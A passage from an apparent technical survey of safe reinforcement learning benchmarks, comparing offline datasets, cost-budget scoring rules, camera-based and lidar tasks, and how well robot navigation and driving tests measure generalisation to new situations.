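How much the objection matters depends on what a paper claims. If it claims that one algorithm learns safe behaviour from scratch better than another, a filter with access to the simulator is not a fair competitor, though its score still helps show what is achievable. But if a paper claims that its method would make a robot safer, the comparison should be fair to an engineer, who can use brakes, a map and a model of the wheels. If the trained policy does worse than a controller with those tools, the paper has not shown that the policy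 is the better choice for that robot.

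## Do the offline datasets built from these suites separate methods?

Offline safe reinforcement learning is meant for situations like that of an engineer who has thousands of hours of driving logs but can't let a half-trained policy practise on the road. The algorithm has to produce a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying any action itself. The dataset records what an agent observed at each step, what it did, and the reward and cost that followed.

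Offline learning avoids dangerous trial and error but makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the algorithm overrates a sharp left turn that no driver in the data made. An online agent would try the turn, crash and lower its estimate. An offline algorithm never gets that feedback, so the error can remain in the finished policy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that underestimating cost makes a policy reckless, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious.

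### How Liu and colleagues built DSRL

Liu and colleagues' DSRL collection has 38 datasets with more than 75,000 recorded episodes. Twenty-one come from Safety-Gymnasium, of which 16 are versions of Goal, Button, Push and Circle and five are velocity tasks. Nine come from MetaDrive and combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities. The eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym cover only Run and Circle, leaving out Reach, the suite's counterpart to Goal.

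For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several online methods, including CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian, and gradually raised or lowered the cost budget during training. The recorded episodes therefore range from cautious to reckless. They plotted each episode's total reward against its total cost and thinned out the crowded areas so that near-duplicates would not dominate the data. In MetaDrive, a rule-based driver controlled the car, with settings that made it more or less aggressive.

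### From raw scores to a table entry

Training uses only the dataset, but testing takes place in the simulator. The standard protocol has three budgets per task: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. With three training seeds and 20 test episodes for each budget, a table entry summarises 180 episodes. Two formulas put the tasks on a common scale:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

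normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε)

R and C are the policy's average return and cost, R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and κ is the budget. The small number ε prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A method counts as safe on a task if its normalised cost, averaged over the three budgets, is below 1.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) breaks down by cost budget the results of its method, B2R, on MetaDrive's easy roads with sparse traffic. Under budgets of 10, 20 and 40, the car's average costs were about 2.6, 21.6 and 32.4, which are 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 times the budgets. The normalised rewards were 0.63, 0.80 and 0.89. If the recorded returns ran from 0 to 400, for example, a reward of 0.63 would mean a return of 252. Averaged over the three budgets, the normalised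 reward is 0.77 and the normalised cost is 0.72, close to the 0.77 and 0.70 in the paper's main results. The entry counts as safe because its average normalised cost is below 1, although the policies went 8% over the middle budget.

The rule can allow much larger violations. A Safety-Gymnasium policy with a cost of 34 regardless of the budget would score 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43 against the three budgets. The average is 0.99, so the policy would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest budget by 70%.

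### The 2023 baselines

Liu and colleagues compared seven methods. The two simplest, BC-All and BC-Safe, use behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions. BC-All trains on every episode, and BC-Safe trains only on those within the cost budget. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) also imitates the data, but its input includes the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed, so a user can change the budget without retraining. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ estimate the future reward and cost of possible actions. COptiDICE reweights the data so that it resembles the behaviour of a better policy within the budget.

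Each cell gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
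| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |

On Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, BC-Safe was the only one of the seven methods with an average cost within budget. CDT earned much more reward and exceeded the budget by only 4% to 6%, so the result depends heavily on the strict cutoff. Four methods met the budget on MetaDrive, but BEAR-Lag and CPQ earned almost no reward, and BC-Safe earned less than half as much as CDT.

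In the paper's own results, BC-Safe kept its cost below the threshold on 31 of 38 tasks, well ahead of CDT's 21, although the paper says it did so on every task.

Some of the tasks are too easy to test safety. BC-All, which imitates unsafe episodes along with safe ones, stayed within the cost budget on seven tasks, six of them versions of Goal or Push. The seventh was Bullet-Safety-Gym's Car Run, where BC-All earned a reward of 0.97. No recorded episode of Car Run had a cost above 40, so filtering the data to a budget of 40 removes nothing.

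At the other extreme, none of the seven met the budget on either version of Safety-Gymnasium's Car Circle. Several handled the nearly identical task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Bullet-Safety-Gym's shorter episodes and longer simulation steps.

Luck also complicates the navigation datasets. Liu and colleagues note that random layouts in Goal sometimes give the robot a clear path, so it earns a high reward at no cost. A filter that keeps low-cost episodes can't distinguish these from episodes in which the robot steered well around a hazard, so BC-Safe may train on relatively few examples of the skill the task is meant to test.

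### Newer methods

B2R is an elaborate form of safe imitation. Like BC-Safe, it discards every episode over budget. It then raises the "cost still allowed" label at every step of the remaining episodes, so that each appears to start with the full budget. If the budget is 20 and an episode had a total cost of 5, B2R adds 15 to each label. The network therefore learns to associate an allowance of 20 with all kinds of safe behaviour, whereas CDT would associate it mainly with episodes that had a total cost of 20.

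In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended CDT differently. Their method, RCDT, gives more weight to episodes with high reward and low cost, and adds estimates of future reward and a cost penalty that adapts during training. It uses one policy for all three budgets. They also tested TraC, which copies desirable episodes and avoids undesirable ones, and FISOR, which learns to recognise states where a violation can still be avoided.

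Keswani and colleagues used the same idea in FOCAL, which aims for reward in states where violations are avoidable and for the smallest possible violation elsewhere. They applied stricter budgets of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other suites. LSPC, another method they compared against, confines the policy to a region it has learned to treat as safe.

In the next table, a method is within budget if its average cost over the whole suite does not exceed the budget, and the highest reward is the highest among those methods only.

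| Results from | Suite | Methods within budget | Highest reward | Next highest | BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium | 3 of 8 | B2R, 0.42 | TraC, 0.40 | 0.34 |
| | Bullet-Safety-Gym | 3 of 8 | B2R, 0.62 | TraC, 0.61 | 0.52 |
| | MetaDrive | 5 of 8 | B2R, 0.72 | CDT, 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Bai and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium | 3 of 10 | RCDT, 0.59 | TraC, 0.46 | 0.40 |
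| | Bullet-Safety-Gym | 5 of 10 | RCDT, 0.63 | TraC and CDT, 0.61 | 0.52 |
| | MetaDrive | 7 of 10 | RCDT, 0.69 | TraC, 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Keswani and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium | 2 of 8 | FOCAL, 0.47 | FISOR, 0.33 | Not tested |
| | Bullet-Safety-Gym | 3 of 8 | FOCAL, 0.54 | LSPC, 0.43 | Not tested |
| | MetaDrive | 3 of 8 | FISOR, 0.36 | FOCAL, 0.35 | Not tested |

Only Keswani and colleagues report the spread between training runs in their main results. The standard deviation of FOCAL's reward averaged about 0.04 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 0.03 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.11 on MetaDrive. Averaging over a whole suite cancels out much of this variation. If the runs are independent, chance could still produce a gap of roughly 0.03 between two methods' averages on the first two suites and 0.06 on MetaDrive. These figures are only a rough guide to the other two papers, which tested different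 methods under different budgets.

By that standard, Bullet-Safety-Gym barely separates the leading methods under the usual budgets. B2R, RCDT, TraC and Bai and colleagues' version of CDT all scored between 0.61 and 0.63. Scores differ more under the stricter budgets, and FOCAL's lead of 0.11 over LSPC is too large to be due to chance.

Safety-Gymnasium is the hardest suite to stay within budget on. B2R and TraC are effectively tied there, while RCDT leads TraC by a large margin that barely changes when only the 11 tasks where both stayed within budget are counted. But RCDT also used more of its cost budget. On level 1 of Car Goal, for instance, it used 99% on average and TraC used 39%. Some of the reward gap may therefore come from RCDT incurring more cost.

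MetaDrive has the largest gaps but also the noisiest results. FOCAL's reward on medium roads with sparse traffic was 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.34, so its three runs must have differed widely. Su and colleagues' test of B2R with less data also looks noisy. On medium roads with average traffic, the normalised cost was 0.33 with 5% of the safe episodes, 2.57 with 20% and 0.09 with 50%. Chance probably explains part of the jump at 20%, since a policy is unlikely to become much more dangerous and then much safer as its data grow.

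BC-Safe is no longer competitive on average. It trails the best method by 0.08 to 0.19 on Safety-Gymnasium, about 0.10 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and more than 0.5 on MetaDrive. On the Ant and Walker velocity tasks, however, it comes within about 0.01 of both B2R and RCDT, so those tasks barely separate the newer algorithms from it.

Broader forms of imitation remain strong. Su and colleagues also tested B2R on six tasks under the stricter budgets that Keswani and colleagues used. On all three of the MetaDrive tasks, B2R had a higher reward and a lower cost than FOCAL. On easy roads with sparse traffic, B2R's reward was 0.60 and FOCAL's was 0.26. The two papers report identical results for FISOR on the six tasks, which suggests that their scales match.

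### What the averages hide

RCDT's average cost on Safety-Gymnasium was 0.95, just within budget, because low costs on the velocity tasks offset high costs in navigation. The average was 0.24 on the five velocity tasks and 1.24 on the 12 versions of Goal, Push and Circle. RCDT exceeded the budget on both Car Circle tasks and on level 2 of Goal with both robots. Bai and colleagues left out the four Button tasks, so the overall average covers 17 tasks.

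Even within a single paper, the choice of tasks can change whether a method counts as safe. In Liu and colleagues' shorter summary, which covers three of the nine MetaDrive tasks, BC-Safe has an average cost of 1.20 and counts as unsafe. Its average over all nine tasks is 0.58, which counts as safe.

Averages over training runs can hide failures too. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the budget on every task. On level 2 of Car Goal, its normalised cost averaged 0.65 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have cost about 1.9 times the budget and the other two almost nothing. An engineer who trained FOCAL once could have ended up with the unsafe policy.

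A method can also meet the budget while doing nothing useful, as happened online. On both Car Button tasks, only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within budget, and both had a normalised reward of about zero, as low as in the worst recorded episodes.

DSRL's MetaDrive cost also combines collisions, leaving the road and speeding, so a single budget can't permit some speeding while ruling out collisions. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) gave CDT several separate budgets on data derived from Safety-Gymnasium. CDT committed severe violations when the combination of budgets was absent from its training data. The standard DSRL protocol would not reveal this weakness, because it sets only one budget at a time.

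### Why the same baseline gets different scores

FISOR's average cost on Safety-Gymnasium is 0.39 in Keswani and colleagues' results and 3.81 in Bai and colleagues', even though the first paper used stricter budgets. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Only Bai and colleagues included Circle tasks, and FISOR's cost was 10 to 18 times the budget on the four they used.

Retraining a method can also change whether it meets the budget. Bai and colleagues retrained CDT with its original code and recommended settings. On six of the 34 tasks they share with Liu and colleagues, CDT met the budget in one paper and exceeded it in the other. On level 2 of Point Push, for example, its cost rose from 0.65 to 1.69. Su and colleagues report two different results for CDT on MetaDrive's medium roads with average traffic. Their main results repeat the 2023 figures, a reward of 0.45 and a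 cost of 0.75, but a separate comparison under the same three budgets gives a reward of 0.81 and a cost of 1.92.

BC-All should be the easiest baseline to reproduce, since it ignores the budget and copies the same data every time. When its scores are converted back to raw costs, the 2023 results and those of Keswani and colleagues agree well on level 2 of Car Goal, at about 36 and 33 per episode. They differ widely on the Swimmer velocity task, at about 160 and 30.

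These discrepancies can change how large an improvement appears. TraC's reward on MetaDrive is 0.35 in Su and colleagues' results and 0.53 in Bai and colleagues', so B2R leads TraC by either 0.37 or 0.19. Determining the size of the lead would require rerunning both methods with the same code and seeds.

### The case for shared data

During online training, each method collects its own experience. If one method happens to find a safe route early, it gets better data from then on, and its final score depends on that luck as well as on how it learns. In DSRL, every method that trains on PointGoal1 gets the same 2,022 episodes, so exploration can't explain why one does better.

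Shared data also allow controlled experiments that would be difficult online. Liu and colleagues provide filters that change one property of a dataset at a time. When they removed the best low-cost episodes and left high-reward, high-cost ones, policies on Bullet-Safety-Gym usually ended up with high rewards and high costs. When they relabelled up to 10% of high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, as faulty records might, CPQ's reward fell sharply on Safety-Gymnasium and its cost rose. Smaller datasets made most methods less safe, particularly BCQ-Lag and CPQ, but CDT still performed well.

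However, most of DSRL's data came from the kind of trial and error that offline learning is supposed to avoid. The simulated robots broke the limits thousands of times under budgets ranging from strict to loose, so the datasets contain many examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. A company's driving logs would contain very few crashes, and an algorithm that learns what to avoid from thousands of violations might do much worse with a handful. The MetaDrive recordings are somewhat closer to real logs because rule-based drivers produced them, but Liu and colleagues deliberately made some of those drivers aggressive. Researchers could better test whether a method can learn from cautious records by using the filters to remove most of the violations before training.

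## Do these benchmarks test perception?

In most of the results so far, the policy did not have to detect hazards itself. On PointGoal1, 16 of its 60 inputs directly indicate where the hazards are. A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, none of which is labelled as hazard information.

A robot with a camera has to recognise that a coloured patch on the floor is a hazard, then estimate its distance from its size and position in the image. The robot also needs memory, because a camera that covers 90 degrees leaves three-quarters of the surroundings out of view, perhaps including a hazard that the robot has just passed and could still reverse into. Safety-Gymnasium's pseudo-lidar covers every direction within its range, so a policy without memory misses very little.

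### Safety-Gymnasium's camera tasks

Safety-Gymnasium also has three camera tasks: Building, Race and FormulaOne. On FormulaOne's walled track, the car has to pass seven goals in a fixed order. It earns reward for getting closer to the next goal and a bonus of 10 for reaching it. At level 0, the track has no obstacles and hitting the wall has no cost. Levels 1 and 2 each have 200 road barriers, and touching a barrier or the wall has a cost of 1. Level 2 has many more of its barriers near the goals.

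These scenes look more varied than a flat floor with coloured circles, but the task barely changes. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which introduces a camera-based benchmark of the same name, points out that the tasks are still about navigation and that the harder levels only add obstacles. Only a few objects, all in Building, move by themselves, and they follow fixed routes.

Method papers rarely use these tasks. Ji and colleagues left them out of their own comparison on 46 single-robot tasks, and none of DSRL's 21 Safety-Gymnasium datasets comes from them. Most work relies on lidar, though SafeDreamer also learned from camera images alone. Tetteh and Fleming used FormulaOne heavily, but at levels 1 and 2 only CLIP received the images, while their policy received a list of 44 numbers.

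Slow simulation is probably one reason. Tetteh and Fleming took about 19 hours to train PPO-Lagrangian on FormulaOne for a million steps, a rate of roughly 15 steps per second. At that speed, a 500-million-step run, the length used in CRAX, would take more than a year.

### The same tasks with a camera

CRAX allows a more direct comparison because its tasks can run with either numerical sensors or a camera. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on the level 1 tasks with ten seeds. Some policies received the usual numerical readings, while others received one 64 by 64 colour image per step from a camera either on the robot or outside it. The outside camera follows the robot from above at an angle in Goal and stays fixed over the arena in Circle.

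On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from the numerical sensors, and even less from the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the box. Results from images also varied more between seeds, and the policies had more trouble staying within the cost budget. All three safe methods had ended very close to the budget on Goal with lidar, but with images they gave up reward and still didn't reliably meet it.

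On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. Unconstrained PPO failed too, so the safety constraint can't be the cause. Hazard recognition may not be the main problem either, because the images also leave out information about the robot's own movement. A policy that has to balance the humanoid from one small still image gets no information about how fast anything is moving, whereas the humanoid's normal input has 376 numbers, including joint positions and velocities.

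The Point robot gives a fairer test of perception because it is a sphere and doesn't have to balance. Even with this robot, the policies had no earlier frames from which to judge speed, so a network with memory might narrow the gap to lidar.

### Six tasks in a first-person game

HASARD has simpler physics than these suites but requires the agent to recognise, remember and predict more. It runs on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The agent receives a first-person image with a 90-degree field of view, and its network has a memory component that can carry information between frames. An episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of game time.

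| Environment | Task | Cause of cost | Changes at higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carry weapons back to the start | Exceeding a weight limit | Obstacles, then acid pits and worthless decoys |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | Picking up harmful items | More harmful items, periodic darkness |
| Collateral Damage | Hit distant targets with rockets | Killing bystanders | Faster and more distant targets, more bystanders |
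| Volcanic Venture | Collect items among lava | Standing on lava | More lava, platforms that change position |
| Precipice Plunge | Descend a cave | Damage from falls | Uneven steps, then moving ones |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Shoot explosive barrels | Hurting bystanders or itself | More barrels, faster bystanders |

In Remedy Rush, the agent has to distinguish health items from harmful ones by their appearance. Level 1 starts with 30 health vials and 40 harmful items, and level 3 starts with 10 vials and 80 harmful items. From level 2 on, the lights also go out periodically. The agent can then stand still, rely on its memory of where the items were, or look for night-vision goggles, which tint the whole image green.

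In Collateral Damage, a rocket takes time to arrive, so the agent has to aim at where a target will be and predict which bystanders will be close to the explosion. In Precipice Plunge, the agent has to judge heights, because only falls beyond a certain distance do damage. Volcanic Venture requires it to judge which platforms are within jumping range. In Armament Burden, obstacles can hide both the weapons and the delivery zone, so the agent has to explore. In Detonator's Dilemma, one explosion can set off the barrels next to it, so the spacing of the barrels matters as much as the position of the bystanders.

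Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and five safe methods on HASARD for 500 million steps with five seeds. PPOPID did best overall. The cost budgets appear to be about 50 in Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge and 5 in the other three environments, judging by where the costs of the Lagrangian methods mostly settled. The table also includes results from a human who played ten episodes of each environment.

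| Environment | PPO, level 1: reward, cost | PPOPID, level 1: reward, cost | Reward given up | PPOPID reward, level 3 | Human reward, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7, 109 | 9.0, 50 | 7% | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8, 52 | 38.2, 4.9 | 25% | 13.5 | 36.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6, 41 | 43.3, 5.0 | 45% | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6, 173 | 45.2, 51 | 12% | 25.8 | 35.3 |
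| Precipice Plunge | 243, 476 | 232, 44 | 5% | 54.0 | 105 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7, 14 | 26.5, 5.3 | 11% | 20.5 | 37.1 |

How much reward an agent gives up to be safe varies widely. At level 1 of Precipice Plunge, a winding staircase gives the agent a safe way down, so PPOPID lost little reward by avoiding falls. In Collateral Damage, where every rocket could hit a bystander, it earned just over half of PPO's reward. At level 3, PPOPID earned only 11% of PPO's reward in Precipice Plunge and 25% in Remedy Rush. In Armament Burden, however, PPOPID earned more than PPO at levels 2 and 3, probably because an overloaded agent slows down, so ignoring the weight limit also hurts its performance on the task.

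Stricter rules led to inactivity, as they did in navigation. In one test at level 1, a violation either ended the episode or erased most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward in five of the six environments, mostly by doing nothing.

Methods also rank differently in HASARD than on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks, where TRPO-Lagrangian did well. In HASARD, it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian in four of the six environments, and its average cost in Precipice Plunge was 309, against PPO-Lagrangian's 45. The two suites differ in much more than their sensors, so images may not be the reason. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a ranking from lidar tasks will hold for cameras.

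Tomilin and colleagues simplified HASARD's images to estimate how much of its difficulty is visual. At level 2 of Armament Burden, they showed each type of object in one fixed colour, which makes objects much easier to recognise. PPOPID's reward rose by 21%, while its cost stayed similar. At level 2 of Precipice Plunge, where agents are rewarded for descending, adding the distance of every pixel raised PPO's reward by 34%. PPO is trained only to maximise reward, so this result doesn't show whether knowing distances helps an agent descend safely.

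A low score in HASARD is not clear evidence of poor perception, because planning and exploration also affect the score. The human player beat PPOPID at level 3 in every environment while staying within the apparent budgets, often with strategies that no trained method learned. These included throwing away heavy weapons far from the delivery zone and pushing barrels away from bystanders before shooting the barrels. Practice on easier levels also helped. In Remedy Rush, PPOPID's level 3 reward was 18.8 when it split 300 million training steps equally between the three levels, compared with 6.7 when it trained only on level 3.

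### Navigating real rooms by camera

*RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a household robot's working conditions. It uses 900 indoor scenes based on real buildings and keeps 50 of them for the final test. A robot 36 centimetres wide receives images from a forward-facing camera and the relative position of a goal. The goal is 4 to 8 metres away by the shortest walkable route. The robot therefore has to recognise the walls and furniture in between, but not the goal.

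At each step, the robot moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 30 degrees or stops. If it stops close enough to the goal, it gets another goal, up to 32 in one episode. The first collision ends the episode. The simulator records a collision when an obstacle keeps the robot from moving the full distance commanded.

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning, safe reinforcement learning and imitation learning. ViNT and NoMaD are general navigation models that learn by copying recorded routes. NoMaD-Neg also learns from recordings that end in a collision and uses them to choose between possible paths. DD-PPO is a version of PPO that trains on several processors at once. The results are for the 50 test scenes.

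| Method | Type of learning | Goals reached per episode | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | Imitation | 0.1 | 465.4 |
| NoMaD | Imitation | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| NoMaD-Neg | Imitation | 4.6 | 25.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Safe reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 13.7 |
| PPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| DD-PPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| DD-PPO with estimated depth | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 3.6 |

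PPO-Lagrangian, the safe method, was slightly ahead of ordinary PPO in the test scenes but reached fewer goals in the training and validation scenes. Lee and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between seeds. The task already gives PPO a strong incentive to avoid collisions, because a crash ends the episode and prevents any further reward.

PPO-Lagrangian also far exceeded its expected cost limit of 0.0001, where each collision has a cost of 1. At roughly 6 metres per goal, its collision rate works out at about 0.7 per episode.

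Imitation learning did worse than reinforcement learning, even though NoMaD trained on the equivalent of about 828 hours of recorded driving. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other methods benefited from interacting with the environment. Training on examples of collisions helped somewhat, since NoMaD-Neg had 17% fewer collisions per kilometre than NoMaD. DD-PPO's lead over PPO is harder to interpret, because DD-PPO trained on eight graphics processors and PPO on one.

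The most informative comparison for perception changes only DD-PPO's inputs. With colour images alone, it collided 8.7 times per kilometre. Adding distances that a pretrained model had estimated from the same images reduced this to 3.6. Adding the simulator's exact distances, so that the policy no longer had to infer distance from the images, reduced it to 1.8, about a fifth of the original rate. Lidar tasks give every policy measured distances, so a low collision rate with lidar is a poor guide to how the same method would do with a camera.

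Even RVN-Bench may be easier than reality, since nothing in its scenes moves. Lee and colleagues tested versions of NoMaD trained on different recordings on a real wheeled robot in offices and a house, with 20 episodes per version. The version trained on simulated recordings reached the first goal in 60% of episodes and had 196 collisions per kilometre, about six times its rate in simulation. Adding real recordings raised the success rate to 75% but left the collision rate almost unchanged, at 191. Training on real recordings alone gave the worst results, though that dataset was much smaller.

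### Can an image warn of a collision?

A camera could have an advantage over a cost signal because a barrier is visible before the car hits it. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP's scores can be used to predict contact at level 2 of FormulaOne. They took frames in which the car was touching nothing and checked whether a contact followed within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds).

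For each score, they calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random frame from shortly before a contact has a higher score than a random frame with no contact coming. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5, and a danger score that rises before collisions has an AUC above 0.5. All 96 AUCs were between 0.149 and 0.497, so even the danger score tended to be lower before a collision than at other times.

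The danger score also contained almost no information about timing. Its correlation with cost was nearly the same whether Tetteh and Fleming compared it with the cost 10 steps earlier or 20 steps later. CLIP was better at detecting a collision already under way. Its confidence score distinguished collision frames from other frames with an AUC of 0.78, although Tetteh and Fleming fitted and tested it on the same frames.

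This is stronger evidence against the danger score than against the score for good driving. A drop in the good-driving score would count as a warning, and that score did drop before contacts. Much of the drop reflected differences between episodes. After Tetteh and Fleming adjusted for these, the AUCs for that score were between 0.322 and 0.465, which is consistent with a weak warning. The cars also covered very little ground on this track, so some contacts may have been slow scrapes with no visible approach.

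### What a real lidar detects

Perception is still a problem when a real lidar replaces the camera. Most mobile robots with a flat-scanning lidar carry it 10 to 20 centimetres above the ground, where it mainly detects people's lower legs. Yet most learning-based navigation methods treat pedestrians as simple shapes such as discs, according to *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026).

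One simulator gives each pedestrian two feet that take turns to move. Each leg is 16 centimetres wide, and the lidar has 216 rays over a full circle. At 3 metres, each leg blocks only about two rays, whereas a pedestrian modelled as a disc 80 centimetres wide would block about nine. One leg stands still while the other swings forward, so a policy can't infer a person's walking speed from the movement of one leg at one moment.

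Modelling pedestrians as discs also leaves out a source of collisions. With a disc, the lidar reading gives the free space between the sensor and the pedestrian. With legs, the rays pass above the shoe and hit the shin. In this simulator, the toes of someone facing the robot are about 22 centimetres closer than the lidar reading. Training only on discs doesn't teach a policy to leave that extra room, so it would be liable to run into people's feet.

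Vaglio and colleagues also added random errors to the distances and replaced 6% of the readings with zero or the maximum range. Their policy receives the last three scans, so it can infer how the legs are moving. They ran the best version on a real robot without further training. Safety-Gymnasium's pseudo-lidar has none of these difficulties.

### Should a benchmark keep perception separate?

One argument for lidar tasks is that leaving perception out makes failures easier to diagnose. If a policy drives into a hazard that its sensors reported accurately, the fault lies in what it learned to do about hazards, whereas a policy with a camera may have overlooked the hazard, misjudged the distance or accepted the risk. Tomilin and colleagues make a similar argument for HASARD's simple physics. They separate vision from precise physical control because combining realistic physics, complex decisions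 and several kinds of sensor would be too hard for current methods.

CRAX's results partly support this reply. On five of its eight tasks, no method learns anything from images, so the scores can't show which method is safer. The lidar versions do separate some methods. Lidar tasks also resemble the problem a robot's policy faces when a separate object detector gives it a list of objects instead of an image. But a real detector misses some objects and misplaces others, while the simulator's list is accurate.

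Finding the cause of a failure also requires results with and without the perception problem. Lee and colleagues could trace most of DD-PPO's collisions to poor distance information because they ran the same task with and without exact distances. Lidar results alone show only how well a method avoids hazards that something else has already found. If the method later fails with a camera, those results help narrow down the cause, but a researcher could not have predicted the failure from them.

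Perception and constraint handling also affect each other. PPO-Lagrangian's rising penalty works if the policy can tell where the hazards are, because it can then steer around them. If the policy can't locate them, a higher penalty mainly teaches it to move less, and it may still hit hazards when it does move. This could be why the safe methods in CRAX lost reward with images and still had trouble meeting the budget. A lidar task can't test how a method handles uncertainty about where the hazards are.

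## Do these benchmarks test generalisation to new situations?

A robot that has learned to avoid hazards in one set of rooms may still hit them in another. Tests can use three kinds of new situation, which differ in how far they depart from training. A fresh draw is another random situation from the generator used in training. A held-out scenario comes from the same generator, but the researcher has made sure that it never appeared in training. A shift changes the generator, for instance by moving the hazards, adding more or making the floor slippery.

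Held-out scenarios matter most when the training set is small. A car trained on 100 roads can memorise where each one bends, and testing it on roads drawn at random from the same 100 would not reveal this.

A change in how often each situation occurs can push a policy over its cost budget even if it handles every situation as before, because the CMDP constraint covers only the average over the training situations. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 10 in open layouts and 60 in crowded ones, and 80% of the training layouts are open. Its average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20, which is within a budget of 25. In a warehouse where half the layouts are crowded, the same policy would average 35. It may also behave worse in layouts unlike any it has trained on, which would add to the cost.

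### What the usual tests cover

In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal, Button and Push tasks, every test episode has a new, randomly generated layout. At 1,000 steps per episode, the 10 million training steps behind OmniSafe's results cover about 10,000 layouts. A policy can hardly memorise a route through each of them, so a good score is evidence that it can handle new arrangements of familiar objects. Holding out some layouts of the same kind for testing would add little. The tasks don't test whether a policy can handle changes in the number of hazards, where they tend to be or how the robot responds to its controls.

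Circle and the velocity tasks vary even less, because their boundaries and speed limits are fixed. Bullet-Safety-Gym and DSRL also test policies on fresh draws of the tasks used in training. In DSRL, for example, a policy trained on recordings of level 1 of Car Goal is tested on that same level. RVN-Bench instead uses held-out scenarios, testing policies in indoor scenes they did not see in training.

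### MetaDrive's test roads

In their original experiments with MetaDrive, Li and colleagues trained driving agents on sets of scenarios of different sizes and found that agents trained on larger and more varied sets drove better in new scenarios. Each generated scenario has a number, so a researcher can reserve a range of numbers for testing.

Tetteh and Fleming had a training pool of 10,000 scenarios and requested numbers 10,000 to 10,049 for testing. Those numbers look new, but the evaluation divided each one by the size of the pool and used the remainder:

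10,000 mod 10,000 = 0, 10,001 mod 10,000 = 1, …, 10,049 mod 10,000 = 49

All 50 test scenarios were therefore in the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming warn that their MetaDrive results do not measure performance on held-out roads. They attribute the problem to the evaluation procedure but do not specify whether MetaDrive or its wrapper code takes the remainder. MetaDrive supports held-out roads, so the wrapper is the likelier cause, but only inspecting the code could settle it.

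A scenario in the pool may never have come up in training, and Tetteh and Fleming did not record which ones did. Each run lasted a million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per episode, so it had at least 1,000 episodes. If every episode picked a scenario at random, the chance that a particular one came up at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Each test road had about a 10% chance of coming up in 1,000 training episodes and a 39% chance in 5,000, so the car would have driven about 5 to 20 of the 50 test roads before. Most of the test may therefore have been on new roads. The same team's earlier evaluation used only 100 scenarios. With 1,000 training episodes, each road would have come up about ten times, so the car had almost certainly practised on every test road.

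### Moving hazards from the centre to the edge

Research on in-context learning has tested agents on layouts with hazards in new places. The network's weights stay fixed after training, and the policy adapts to a new layout by taking its earlier episodes there as input, including their rewards and costs. If the agent hit a hazard in the first episode, it can go around that spot in the second.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an unseen goal is a weak test of generalisation. If all the training goals are on the black squares of a chessboard, a policy can reach a white square by combining what it learned about the squares around it. They therefore concentrated goals and obstacles near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. A location at distance d from the centre has a probability proportional to

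e^(−αd) in training, and e^(αd) in testing

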